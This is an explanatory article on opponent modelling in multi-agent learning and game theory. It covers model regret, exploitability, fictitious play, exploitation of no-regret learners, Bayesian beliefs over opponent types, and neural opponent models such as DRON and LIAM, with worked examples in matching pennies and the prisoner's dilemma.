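# Opponent modelling in multi-agent learning and the costs of wrong opponent models

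## What an opponent model is and what it means for one to be wrong

Opponent modelling is the part of artificial intelligence and game theory that deals with predicting what another decision-maker will do, usually so that an agent can choose its own actions accordingly. Examples include a poker program that estimates how often a rival bluffs and a driverless car that predicts whether the van ahead will pull out. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) describe a model as a function that takes some part of the observed history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent. They trace the word "opponent" to early work on competitive games such as chess, and many researchers kept it after the field had spread to teams and negotiations. An opponent is therefore any other decision-maker in the same game, including one whose goals are identical to the agent's.

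Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) point out in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* that automated negotiators and bidding agents now deal with one another repeatedly on the Web. Each encounter adds to a record that one agent can use to predict another, but the record is always partial. A seller sees that a buyer turned down an offer, but not whether the buyer values the goods at less or is holding out for a better price. An agent's model of its opponent is therefore usually wrong to some degree, and what matters in practice is how much a given error worsens the agent's results.

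### Two small games

In a repeated game, the same players play round after round. In each round, every player chooses an action and receives a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. A policy (game theorists say "strategy") is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, where the situation can include what happened in earlier rounds. A player's return is its total payoff over all rounds, often with later rounds given less weight. A reinforcement learning agent tries actions and shifts its policy towards whatever raised its return, without being told which actions are good.

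Two games are enough to show most of what can go wrong. In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins agree and pays 1 if they differ, so the game is zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma each player cooperates or defects. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used both games with these stakes, and their payoffs for the dilemma are as follows, the row player's first:

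| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. If the matcher plays heads with probability p and the opponent plays heads with probability q, the matcher expects (2p − 1)(2q − 1) per round. When q is above one half, the second bracket is positive, so the matcher does best by always playing heads (p = 1). When q is below one half, it does best by always playing tails. Any change in q that crosses one half, however small, therefore switches the best response from one extreme to the other. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the best response never changes, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so predicting the other player's move doesn't help a player choose.

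A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each a best response to the others. One round of the prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, in which both players defect. Matching pennies also has only one, in which both players toss a fair coin. The infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, of which Foerster and colleagues single out two. In one, both players always defect, and each averages −2 a round. In the other, both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, and each averages −1. Predicting the opponent's policy is useful in the repeated game because a player who knows that the other reciprocates has a reason to cooperate.

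### What a model is about

The simplest model describes the opponent's current behaviour, for example that it plays heads 60% of the time. A coarser model sorts the opponent into a class, such as "aggressive" or "defensive", and the agent then picks a reply prepared for that class.

Other models estimate what the opponent wants or knows. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, built one for a game in which two agents race for food on a small grid and see only part of it. Their network turns the opponent's observed movements into a map of where it is probably heading. The learning agent did better with the map than without it, even against a food-seeking opponent it had not met in training. The advantage disappeared against a fully informed opponent that chased the agent rather than the food, and on grids with so much food that both versions did well. When Petran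 and Edelkamp blanked out the map after training, some of the benefit remained, which suggests that a good part of it came from steadier training rather than better guesses during play.

A model can also describe how the opponent learns. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods assumed fixed behaviour to avoid having to track changes. A matcher can know the opponent's current rate of heads exactly and still not know what the opponent will do after losing five rounds in a row.

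An agent with no component labelled "opponent model" still makes assumptions about its opponents. Albrecht and Stone call this implicit modelling. An agent that picks from a stock of expert policies, each good against a certain sort of opponent, has assumptions about opponents' behaviour built into the stock. An ordinary reinforcement learner, as Foerster and colleagues observe, treats the other agent as a static part of the environment. The minimax search of classic chess programs, which looks for the move with the best worst case, models the opponent as judging every position by the exact negative of the program's own evaluation. Explicit models are easier for an engineer to inspect, and different planning methods can share them. Implicit models can fit prediction and planning together more closely, but their assumptions may go unnoticed.

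### Model regret and exploitability

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) distinguishes two reasons a model can be wrong. The designer may have assumed the wrong kind of opponent, or the assumption may be right but the observations too few and too noisy, because the opponent randomises and the cards are dealt at random. More data helps with the second problem but may do nothing for the first.

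Neither kind of error costs anything until the agent acts on it. Write u(a, b) for what the agent expects to earn by playing policy a against opponent policy b, and BR(b) for the best response to b. If the opponent's actual policy is o and the agent's model of it is m, then

model regret = u(BR(o), o) − u(BR(m), o)

Nguyen and colleagues use this definition. Both terms are scored against the same actual opponent, so the regret is zero whenever the model leads to the right reply, however poorly it describes the opponent. A matcher that estimates the chance of heads at 60% when it is really 90% still plays heads, and so has no regret. If it estimates 51% when the truth is 49%, it plays heads when tails would be better, but the regret is only 0.04 a round because there is little to win against an opponent that close to even. Nguyen and colleagues add a more general case of harmless error. If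 two opponent policies would give the learner the same observations, including its own payoffs, however it played, they have the same best responses, and mistaking one for the other causes no regret.

Good results are therefore weak evidence of a good opponent model. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek (equivalent to matching pennies) and scored their forecasts of the opponent's moves separately from their payoffs. Fine-tuning one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves raised its payoffs in both roles against the opponent it trained on. But its forecasts of the opponent's move probabilities were still less accurate than always guessing 50%, with a mean squared error of 0.131 against 0.052. This comparison rests on only six recorded matches, though the gap is large.

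Exploitability is a different quantity, and it belongs to zero-sum games with two players. Let v be the value of the game, meaning what the agent earns when both sides play an equilibrium. For a policy π,

exploitability = v − min u(π, x)

where x runs over every policy the opponent could possibly adopt. In a zero-sum game the x that leaves the agent with least is also the opponent's own best response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, accordingly write the same quantity from the other side of the table, as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its game value. Neither o nor m appears in the formula. Exploitability is a property of the policy that the agent plays, and an accurate model does nothing to lower it. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero.

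Take a matcher whose model puts the opponent's heads at 60%, and who therefore always plays heads. The figures below are per round:

| What the opponent really does | Always heads earns | Best response earns | Model regret | Fair coin earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 60% of the time | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads 40% of the time | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Notices, and always plays tails | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

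Always playing heads has an exploitability of 1 in every row, including the first, where the model is perfect. The fair coin has an exploitability of 0 throughout. If the model is right, five rounds of gains offset the loss from one round after the opponent has adapted. Whether the matcher gains overall from always playing heads therefore depends on both the opponent's rate of heads and how long the opponent takes to notice.

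The regret of 2 in the last row needs care because it compares the matcher with someone who always plays tails against an opponent who always plays tails, and this opponent has just shown that it can change its action. The simple formula is fine for an opponent whose action stays the same. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a notion of regret for opponents who respond to the history of play, but it leads to a harder optimisation problem.

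The fair coin is safe, but it forgoes a gain of 0.2 a round in the first two rows. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives a starker example from rock-paper-scissors, in which equilibrium play earns 0 against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper earns 1. An agent can also depart only partly from equilibrium, giving up some of the gain to risk less.

Both costs also occur in larger games. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, Li and Huang tested a program that immediately played a best response to a cautious but incomplete model of its opponent. Against one scripted opponent whose play was only slightly off equilibrium, the program ended 0.66 chips a hand below the value of the game. The opponent was not trying to exploit the program's weaknesses, so the loss came from the model. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues,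 2020) gives an example of the other cost, also in Leduc. Its reinforcement learner lost 0.72 a game to a program that approximates equilibrium play, but a best-responding adversary could win about 2.4 a game from the learner, averaged over the two seats. That is slightly more than such an adversary could win from a player choosing at random.

Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so reinforcement learning can search for the best response. In big games the search is only approximate, so it gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Exploitability is also a coarse measure. Timbers and colleagues remark that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable.

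### Partners and mixed interests

Exploitability makes sense in zero-sum games because the opponent that would hurt the agent most also has the most to gain from doing so. In other games, the most harmful opponent may not be the one that gains the most.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the most harmful opponent always defects. An agent that also always defects can never average less than −2 a round, so no policy has a better worst case. But over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, it earns 0 in the first round and −2 in each of the other nine, for a total of −18, whereas tit-for-tat would have earned −10. Against a partner who always defects, constant defection earns −20 and tit-for-tat earns −21. Guarding against the worst case therefore gains one point if the partner always defects and loses eight if the partner plays tit-for-tat. Playing one's half of an equilibrium also no longer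 guarantees the equilibrium payoff, as it does in matching pennies, where a fair coin averages 0 against any opponent. Tit-for-tat averages −1 a round only if the other player cooperates too.

When payoffs are fully shared, the worst-case standard is even odder, because the worst partner ruins its own score too. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which studies teamwork with strangers, gives a small example. Two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same time, and they succeed only if the objects differ. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that tosses a coin succeeds half the time with either partner, one with the right model always succeeds, and one with the wrong model never does. No single choice is right for both partners, so tossing a coin, which protected the agent at no loss in matching pennies, now gives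 up half of the attainable successes.

Wang and colleagues prefer to measure cooperative regret, which is the return a given partner would achieve with its best possible teammate minus the return it achieves with the agent. It has the same form as model regret but applies to any policy, including one that doesn't use a model. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compare worst-case regret of this kind with worst-case payoff. A partner with whom nobody could score anything dominates the worst-case payoff but contributes zero regret. The paper keeps both measures because staying above some minimum payoff can matter more than coming close to the best possible result, for instance in surgery.

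Wang and colleagues also tested a method that prepares an agent for the worst partner by training it against return-minimising teammates. The method performed best in a simulated kitchen where each half holds everything a cook needs, so the agent could manage alone. In two tasks where nothing gets done without coordination, it performed worst of the methods they compared with their own.

Training partners to maximise regret does not by itself prevent sabotage. A partner can produce high regret by working well with one ideal teammate and sabotaging anyone who plays differently. Wang and colleagues trained partners to maximise regret in a five-step game with an explicit sabotage move, and the partners chose that move with near certainty in over a third of the 341 possible situations. Requiring the partners to remain workable teammates from every situation they reached in training brought the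 probability of sabotage close to zero.

For games of mixed interests, one substitute is to test against the most selfish opponent instead of the most harmful one. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020), which concerns opponents who make mistakes, reports exploitability for zero-sum games and the payoff against a perfectly rational, selfish opponent for other games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish and patient opponent does best by cooperating with tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat scores −1 a round on this test, compared with about −2 against an opponent bent on harm. Testing against a selfish opponent can still reveal real weaknesses. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) warns that agents from positive-sum settings, where both sides can gain, may have learned to cooperate in a way that others can exploit.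 For example, an agent that cooperates unconditionally averages −1 a round with a reciprocating partner, but −3 with a selfish one that has worked out that it never retaliates.

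## Treating the other agents as fixed

The simplest assumption an agent can make about its opponents is that their policies stay the same. An opponent whose policy does stay the same is called stationary, and learning to play against one is an ordinary single-agent problem. Researchers call an agent that treats every opponent as stationary a naive learner. If its opponents are learning too, its model is wrong from the first round, though the error can take a long time to show up in its results.

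### Folding the others into the environment

The cheapest version leaves the other agents out altogether. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, call it independent learning. The agent keeps one number Q(a) for each of its own actions, an estimate of what that action pays. After playing a and receiving r, it updates

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a))

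where the learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far one new payoff pulls the estimate. Against a stationary opponent, Q(a) settles at the action's true average payoff, provided the agent keeps trying every action and lowers λ slowly. Against an opponent that is also learning, that average keeps moving and the guarantee lapses. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, called this view of the world "solipsistic".

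The method has survived because an independent learner doesn't have to see what the other agents did, or even know that they exist. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tests two learning algorithms, one of which is of this kind. In the paper's repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that train only against another learner end up defecting.

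A joint-action learner also watches what the others do. It stores a value Q(a, b) for every combination of its own action a and the opponent's action b, counts how often the opponent has played each b, and scores its own actions by

EV(a) = Σ Q(a, b) × (share of past rounds in which the opponent played b)

with the sum running over the opponent's actions. Claus and Boutilier compared the two kinds of learner in a game where two agents each pick one of two actions, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both kinds learned to coordinate within 50 rounds, and the joint-action learners were only slightly ahead. The weighted sum comes out close to the running average that an independent learner keeps anyway, so the extra information hardly changed what the agents did.

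A second game shows what the assumption can cost even between partners with identical interests. Both agents receive the payoff in the cell:

| | Partner plays first | Partner plays second | Partner plays third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Early on, both agents choose more or less at random. Against a random partner, the first and third actions average −30 and the second averages 0.67, so both agents drift to the second. Each agent's choice then reinforces the other's, and they earn 2 a round instead of a possible 10. Each agent judged its partner's behaviour correctly at the time, but the partner was choosing at random only because it had just started learning.

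Claus and Boutilier prove that in fully cooperative games, both kinds of learner eventually reach an equilibrium if learning rates and experimentation fall off suitably. The equilibrium may not be a good one, and reaching it may take very long, partly because old counts of the partner's moves are hard to outweigh. In another of their games, the partner plays one action for a long time and then switches to a better one. Given the payoffs, the new action must make up five sixths of the partner's recorded moves before the agent's best response changes. After 1,000 rounds of the old action, this takes 5,000 rounds of the new one, and the agent earns 6 instead of 7 in each of those 5,000 rounds.

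### Fictitious play

Counting an opponent's past actions and best-responding to the frequencies is a much older idea. George Brown proposed it under the name fictitious play, in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and a 1951 paper, as a way to calculate the value of zero-sum games. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's players updated in turn, whereas almost all later authors have them update simultaneously. The difference can matter when two players want to choose the same action but start with different ones. If both update at once, each switches to the action the other has just abandoned, and they mismatch again.

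Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that when both players in a finite two-player zero-sum game follow the rule, the frequencies of their actions approach equilibrium. Later proofs cover other classes of games, including games with two actions per player and games with identical payoffs, though some of these proofs require conditions on how the players break ties. But convergence can be very slow. Daskalakis and Pan constructed zero-sum games with n actions per player in which the error can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) after t rounds. At that rate, with ten actions, cutting the error to a tenth could take ten billion times as many rounds.

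The frequencies may also never settle. Suppose the row player scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the column player has a third option that gives the row player 1/4 whatever it plays. Any policy that plays the row player's first action between a quarter and three quarters of the time is then an equilibrium policy. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that in games like this one, if the players start with no prior beliefs, the row player's frequencies approach this range but never settle at any point in it, however the players break ties.

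Outside the favourable classes, even the approach to equilibrium can fail. In 1964 Shapley gave an example in which each player chooses a number from 1 to 3. Player 1 scores 1 point for matching player 2's number. Player 2 scores 1 point for choosing the number just below player 1's, with 3 counting as just below 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random and each averages 1/3 of a point.

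If both players begin with 1 under fictitious play, player 2 shifts to 3 after seeing enough 1s, player 1 follows, player 2 moves on to 2, and play continues through a cycle of six pairs: (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1). A player shifts only when the opponent's recent play outweighs all the earlier evidence, so the runs keep getting longer. In the long run, each run lasts about 1.466 times as long as the one before, and each cycle nearly ten times as long as the last. The frequencies therefore keep oscillating and never converge to one third.

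Both players still score more than they would in equilibrium. Exactly one of them scores in every round of the circuit, so together they average 1 a round, against 2/3 in equilibrium. Each player's running average ends up swinging between about 0.41 and 0.59. Players do this well even though they forecast terribly during their losing runs, when they meet the same action hundreds of times and go on predicting a mixture. People seem to cycle too. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports strong cycles in an experiment with fixed pairs of players in games of this type, although average play stayed close to equilibrium.

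### Losing every round with the right frequencies

In matching pennies, a player who treats the opponent as fixed can lose every round. Suppose the matcher uses fictitious play, choosing the side the opponent has shown more often, or heads when the counts are level. An opponent who knows this rule can keep the same tally, predict the matcher's choice, and show the other side of the coin.

| Round | Heads–tails recorded so far | Matcher plays | Opponent plays | Matcher's payoff |
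|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 2 | 0–1 | Tails | Heads | −1 |
| 3 | 1–1 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 4 | 1–2 | Tails | Heads | −1 |

The pattern repeats forever. After 100 rounds the matcher has recorded 50 heads and 50 tails, which is the equilibrium frequency, and has lost every round. It would have broken even by showing heads every time against the same sequence.

The matcher's estimate is accurate as an average over all rounds, but the matcher plays each round separately. The tally fully determines the opponent's next action, and a single frequency cannot represent that dependence. An estimate of 50/50 also favours neither side of the coin, so the matcher's choice depends on a tie-break or on a lead of one, and the opponent controls both. This does not contradict Robinson's theorem, which covers two players who both follow the rule and concerns their frequencies.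 Both players here show heads half the time, but their choices differ in every round, whereas in equilibrium they would be independent.

### Opponents that model the learner

The opponent in the table needs to know the rule exactly, including how it breaks ties. Chang and Kaelbling (2001), in *Playing is believing*, showed that a rougher idea of how the other side learns is enough to gain an advantage. They classify learners by how much history a learner can remember and how much memory it attributes to the opponent. Fictitious play, Q-learning and policy hill climbing all remember the full history but treat the opponent as having no memory. In policy hill climbing, the agent keeps explicit probabilities for its actions and, after each round, shifts a small amount of probability towards the action with the highest estimated payoff.

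Chang and Kaelbling's agent, PHC-Exploiter, estimates the hill climber's current policy from its recent moves. It estimates the hill climber's learning rate from how much that policy has changed since the previous window of moves. PHC-Exploiter always plays its best action while it is winning, and changes its policy gradually, at the hill climber's estimated learning rate, while it is losing.

In matching pennies, where the exploiter wants the coins to differ, a cycle starts with the exploiter showing heads every time against a hill climber that is showing tails. The hill climber gradually shifts towards heads, and the exploiter wins on average until the hill climber reaches 50% heads. The exploiter then loses on average while it reduces its own heads towards one half and the hill climber continues to 100% heads. When the hill climber gets there, the exploiter switches to tails and starts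 winning again. If one unit of time is how long the hill climber would take to go from 0% to 100% heads, the exploiter gains 1/4 in the winning stretch and loses 1/12 in the losing stretch. Each stretch lasts half a unit, so the exploiter averages a gain of 1/6 per round. This gain depends on the exploiter being able to change its whole policy in one round, which the hill climber can't do.

That figure assumes perfect knowledge of the hill climber's policy and learning rate. When the exploiter estimated both from windows of 5,000 rounds, it earned about 0.08 a round over 100,000 rounds, in a game whose equilibrium payoff is 0. Against a multiplicative-weights learner, which chooses actions at random with probabilities that rise smoothly with their past payoffs, the exploiter earned only the equilibrium payoff.

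Multiplicative weights is a no-regret algorithm. Regret here means how much more the agent would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, against the same sequence of opposing moves, which differs from the model regret defined earlier. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks to zero. Fictitious play is not a no-regret algorithm, because the matcher in the table had a regret of 1 per round indefinitely.

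Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) ask in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* how much a better-informed player, the optimiser, can take from such a learner. They compare the optimiser's payoff with the Stackelberg value, which is what it would earn if it could publicly commit to a policy and the learner then best-responded. This value is never lower than the optimiser's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and it is often higher. If none of the learner's actions is redundant (never better than some mixture of the others), the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. It plays the policy it would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly better for the learner than any other. A no-regret learner can then choose other actions in only a vanishing share of rounds. The guarantee weakens with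 more than one learner, and *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimiser gets strictly less than the Stackelberg value.

Sometimes the optimiser can go well beyond the Stackelberg value. In this game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, the optimiser picks the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
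| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0. It gets a positive payoff from Right only if it plays Bottom more than half the time, and a learner that best-responds to such a policy chooses Mid. Now suppose the learner nearly always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, as the multiplicative-weights algorithm does, and the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first 500 rounds, Left has a total of 5, Right has 0 and Mid has −500. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within five rounds. Mid gains 1 a round but needs all 500 rounds to make up its deficit, so the learner plays Right and the optimiser gets 2 a round, or about 1 a round averaged over all 1,000 rounds.

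The learner has no regret by the usual measure, since it earned about 0 and no single action would have earned more over the 1,000 rounds. But in the 495 or so rounds when it played Right, it would have earned 1 each time by playing Mid. Swap regret captures this loss because it compares each action with the alternatives over only the rounds in which the agent chose it. Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the optimiser averages no more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The same cap holds for any no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions. Matching pennies meets both conditions, so a no-regret matcher is safe there. A known construction turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. Even so, the Stackelberg value is at least as much as the optimiser could get in any equilibrium.

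### Partial remedies

An agent can soften the assumption by forgetting old rounds. If it counts only the last 60, it takes about 50 rounds to register a partner's change of action instead of 5,000. Claus and Boutilier's first experiments with limited histories were encouraging. In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young found coordination games in which fictitious play never converges, and showed that players who eventually forget old actions and make small random deviations learn to coordinate in the long run.

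Discarding old observations reduces accuracy when the opponent is stationary. Against an opponent that shows heads 60% of the time, a matcher that follows the majority of the last 9 rounds picks the wrong side 27% of the time and earns 0.09 a round, instead of the 0.2 it would earn by always choosing heads. With a window of 99 rounds, it is wrong about 2% of the time. A short memory also gives no protection against an opponent that knows the rule, since that opponent can keep the same tally.

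Littman's minimax-Q learning does not predict the opponent. The agent learns a value for each pair of actions in each situation, then chooses the probabilities that maximise its payoff against the worst possible reply. In matching pennies it learns to play heads and tails with equal probability, which is safe but wins nothing on average from a biased opponent. The method suits zero-sum games, but in the cooperative game with the −100 penalties it chooses the second action to guard against the worst case, and so earns at most 2.

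A third approach keeps hill climbing but varies the step size. *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) summarises the rule as "learn quickly while losing, slowly while winning", or WoLF, for "win or learn fast". With plain gradient ascent, in which both players take small steps towards higher payoff, average payoffs converge in simple repeated games, but the policies may keep circling. *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2001) proves that the policies also converge to equilibrium when both players use the variable rate. The hill climber that lost 0.08 a round to PHC-Exploiter was a WoLF learner.

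Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's AWESOME ("adapt when everybody is stationary, otherwise move to equilibrium") tests during play whether the other agents are fixed. The algorithm starts from a precomputed equilibrium and repeatedly checks whether the others' play still looks stationary. If it does, AWESOME moves to a best response. If the check fails, it returns to the equilibrium and starts again. It learns to best-respond to stationary opponents and reaches equilibrium against copies of itself. Its weakness is that it responds to every kind of change in the same way. In matching pennies, PHC-Exploiter can gain from a hill climber whose strategy drifts predictably, but AWESOME returns to the equilibrium once it detects the drift, and gets the equilibrium payoff of 0. Outside zero-sum games, it isn't guaranteed even its equilibrium payoff.

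### When the assumption is good enough

Many opponents are stationary, such as a program that is no longer being trained and keeps no record of past encounters. Others change for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the agent may then only need to learn from a window of recent observations of suitable length. Claus and Boutilier consider independent learning appropriate when an agent can't identify the others' actions or has no reason to think they are acting strategically.

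Treating the opponent as fixed also works better when its policy changes slowly compared with the time the agent needs to estimate it. PHC-Exploiter relies on this, since it treats the hill climber as fixed within each window of 5,000 rounds and checks for changes in its policy only between windows. The assumption leads to large losses when the opponent's next move depends on the agent's past moves and the opponent gains from the agent's mistakes, as in the matching-pennies table.

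Fictitious play also remains sound for Brown's original purpose, finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Because one program plays both sides, it doesn't matter who wins the individual rounds, only how often each action has been played by the end.

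## Building a model from observed play

The matcher that lost every round modelled its opponent with a single frequency, although the opponent's next move depended on earlier play. A richer model could have captured that dependence, but richer models need more data, more computation or stronger assumptions about the opponent.

### Counting actions in each situation

A simple way to improve fictitious play is to keep separate counts for separate situations. The opponent that beat the matcher alternated between tails and heads. A matcher that counts what follows tails and what follows heads has seen both transitions after three rounds, so it wins every round from the fourth on, as long as the opponent keeps alternating.

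The hard part is deciding what counts as a situation. As Albrecht and Stone explain, a model predicts unreliably if it conditions on too little history and learns too slowly if it conditions on too much. If a situation consists of both players' moves in the last five rounds of matching pennies, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 situations, and seeing each one 20 times takes more than 20,000 rounds. Some methods therefore decide during play what to condition on. One uses the shortest stretch of history whose predictions stay close to those of the longest.

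A sensible initial model also helps when there are few observations. Some poker programs start by assuming that the opponent plays an equilibrium policy, then adjust the model towards the observed frequencies. Suppose the equilibrium policy raises a third of the time in some situation, and the program treats this as 12 imaginary observations, four of them raises. If the opponent then raises six times out of six, the estimate becomes 10/18, or 56%, whereas the raw count would give 100%. The drawback is that the model still predicts equilibrium play in situations it has no observations of.

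A finite automaton is a more compact model. It has a few internal states, an action for each, and rules for moving between them; tit-for-tat needs only two states. But learning one from observed play is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A deterministic automaton also cannot represent an opponent that randomises.

### A belief over types

An agent can learn much faster if it starts with a list of complete policies, called types, and only has to work out which one the opponent is following. Each observed action is then evidence about the opponent's behaviour in every situation, including those that have not come up yet. The agent gives each type a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule:

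P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) / P(action)

where P(action) is the sum of P(action | type) × P(type) over all the types on the list.

For example, an opponent in matching pennies might be one of two types, which are equally likely at first. One shows heads 90% of the time and the other 40%. If the opponent shows tails, multiplying each type's probability of tails by its prior probability gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the probability of the 90% type falls to 0.05/0.35, or 14%. The table continues the calculation as the opponent then shows heads three times in a row. Its last two columns give the matcher's next move if it best-responds to the most likely type alone or to the average prediction of both types.

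| Seen so far | 90% type | 40% type | Predicted chance of heads | Reply to likeliest type | Reply to whole belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 65% | Tie | Heads |
| T | 14% | 86% | 47% | Tails | Tails |
| T, H | 27% | 73% | 54% | Tails | Heads |
| T, H, H | 46% | 54% | 63% | Tails | Heads |
| T, H, H, H | 65% | 35% | 73% | Heads | Heads |

This method is fast because it only has to choose between the listed policies. If the opponent follows neither policy, the probabilities still add up to one and can concentrate on a type that predicts badly.

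### Acting on the likeliest type or on the whole belief

After tails, heads, heads, the 40% type is slightly more likely, and a matcher that considers only that type plays tails. But averaged over both types, tails loses 0.26 a round and heads gains 0.26. Heads does better because it earns 1.6 more a round than tails against the 90% type, while tails earns only 0.4 more than heads against the 40% type. An agent that considers only the more likely type ignores what it could lose if the opponent is the other type.

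The gap can be much wider. In the cooperative game with the −100 penalties, suppose the partner always plays its first action or always plays its third. Matching it yields 10, choosing the opposite extreme yields −100, and the second action yields 0 either way. An agent that is 51% sure of one type and acts as if it were certain has an expected payoff of about −44. An agent that weighs both types by their probability plays the second action until it is about 91% sure of one of them.

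When the agent has little evidence, responding only to the most likely type makes it switch completely from one strategy to another after one or two observations. Weighting every type by its probability makes the agent's play steadier, but its replies then depend heavily on the starting probabilities, which the designer chose. This also takes more computation, since the agent has to score each action against every type. As evidence accumulates, the belief concentrates on one type and the two approaches come to lead to the same actions.

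*Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (Goodman and Lucas, 2020) cites an experiment by Nathan Sturtevant and Michael Bowling in the card game Spades. Using a single model of the opponent worked best when the model was correct, but could lead to major losses when it was wrong. A weighted combination of three models performed better against an unknown opponent.

### Networks trained on many opponents

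If the designer cannot list the types or name the relevant situations, a neural network can learn to predict the opponent's next action from the record of play. It can generalise to situations that are not in that record, but it usually needs a lot of data before the game starts and is hard to correct during the game. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) adds that it is often unclear how an agent should use predictions that are only partly reliable.

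DRON does not explicitly predict the opponent's actions. One network takes the state of the game as input, and another takes facts about the opponent, such as how often it has advanced or retreated. In one version, the last layers combine the two networks' outputs. In the other, several "expert" networks each estimate the value of every action, and the opponent network sets each expert's weight. These weights resemble a belief over opponent types, except that the types form during training, with the agent's own reward as the only feedback.

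He and colleagues tested DRON in a simple football game on a grid, against a scripted opponent that chose an attacking or a defensive style at random before each game. They also trained ordinary agents against one style only, which shows what preparing for the wrong opponent costs:

| Agent | Reward against attacker | Reward against defender |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on attacker only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
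| Trained on defender only | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Trained on both, no opponent network | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON with experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

An agent that mistakes a defender for an attacker loses 0.024 a game, while one that makes the opposite mistake loses 1.169. DRON recovered most of what the ordinary agent lost against the attacker, and lost very little against the defender. DRON was also tested in a quiz game built from the logs of human players, where the first to buzz gets to answer. Its largest gains came against people who buzz very late, against whom the ordinary agent lost about 1 point a question and both versions of DRON gained points. Training the opponent network to also predict the opponent's action or type helped the simpler version of DRON but not the one with experts.

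DRON needs to observe what the opponent does. LIAM, introduced by Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needs that information only during training. At every step, an encoder compresses the agent's own observations and actions into a short vector, which the agent's policy takes as an extra input. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from this vector, and is discarded after training.

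In one of their three test games, two agents must each reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour and has to be told its own. In one episode the LIAM agent was red, but by the seventh step its vector indicated blue and it headed for the blue landmark. It had been sending messages and watching its partner's reactions, and after the tenth step the vector changed and the agent turned towards the red landmark. In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of an agent that could see everything the other did than to those of an agent with memory but no explicit model. A network trained to identify which of the ten fixed policies it faced did nearly as well in the colour game, where the policies were easy to tell apart, but worse in the other two. These scores come from play against the same ten policies that LIAM trained on. Papoudakis and colleagues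 also warn that if the other agent's actions don't affect what the LIAM agent sees, the vector can represent only an average opponent.

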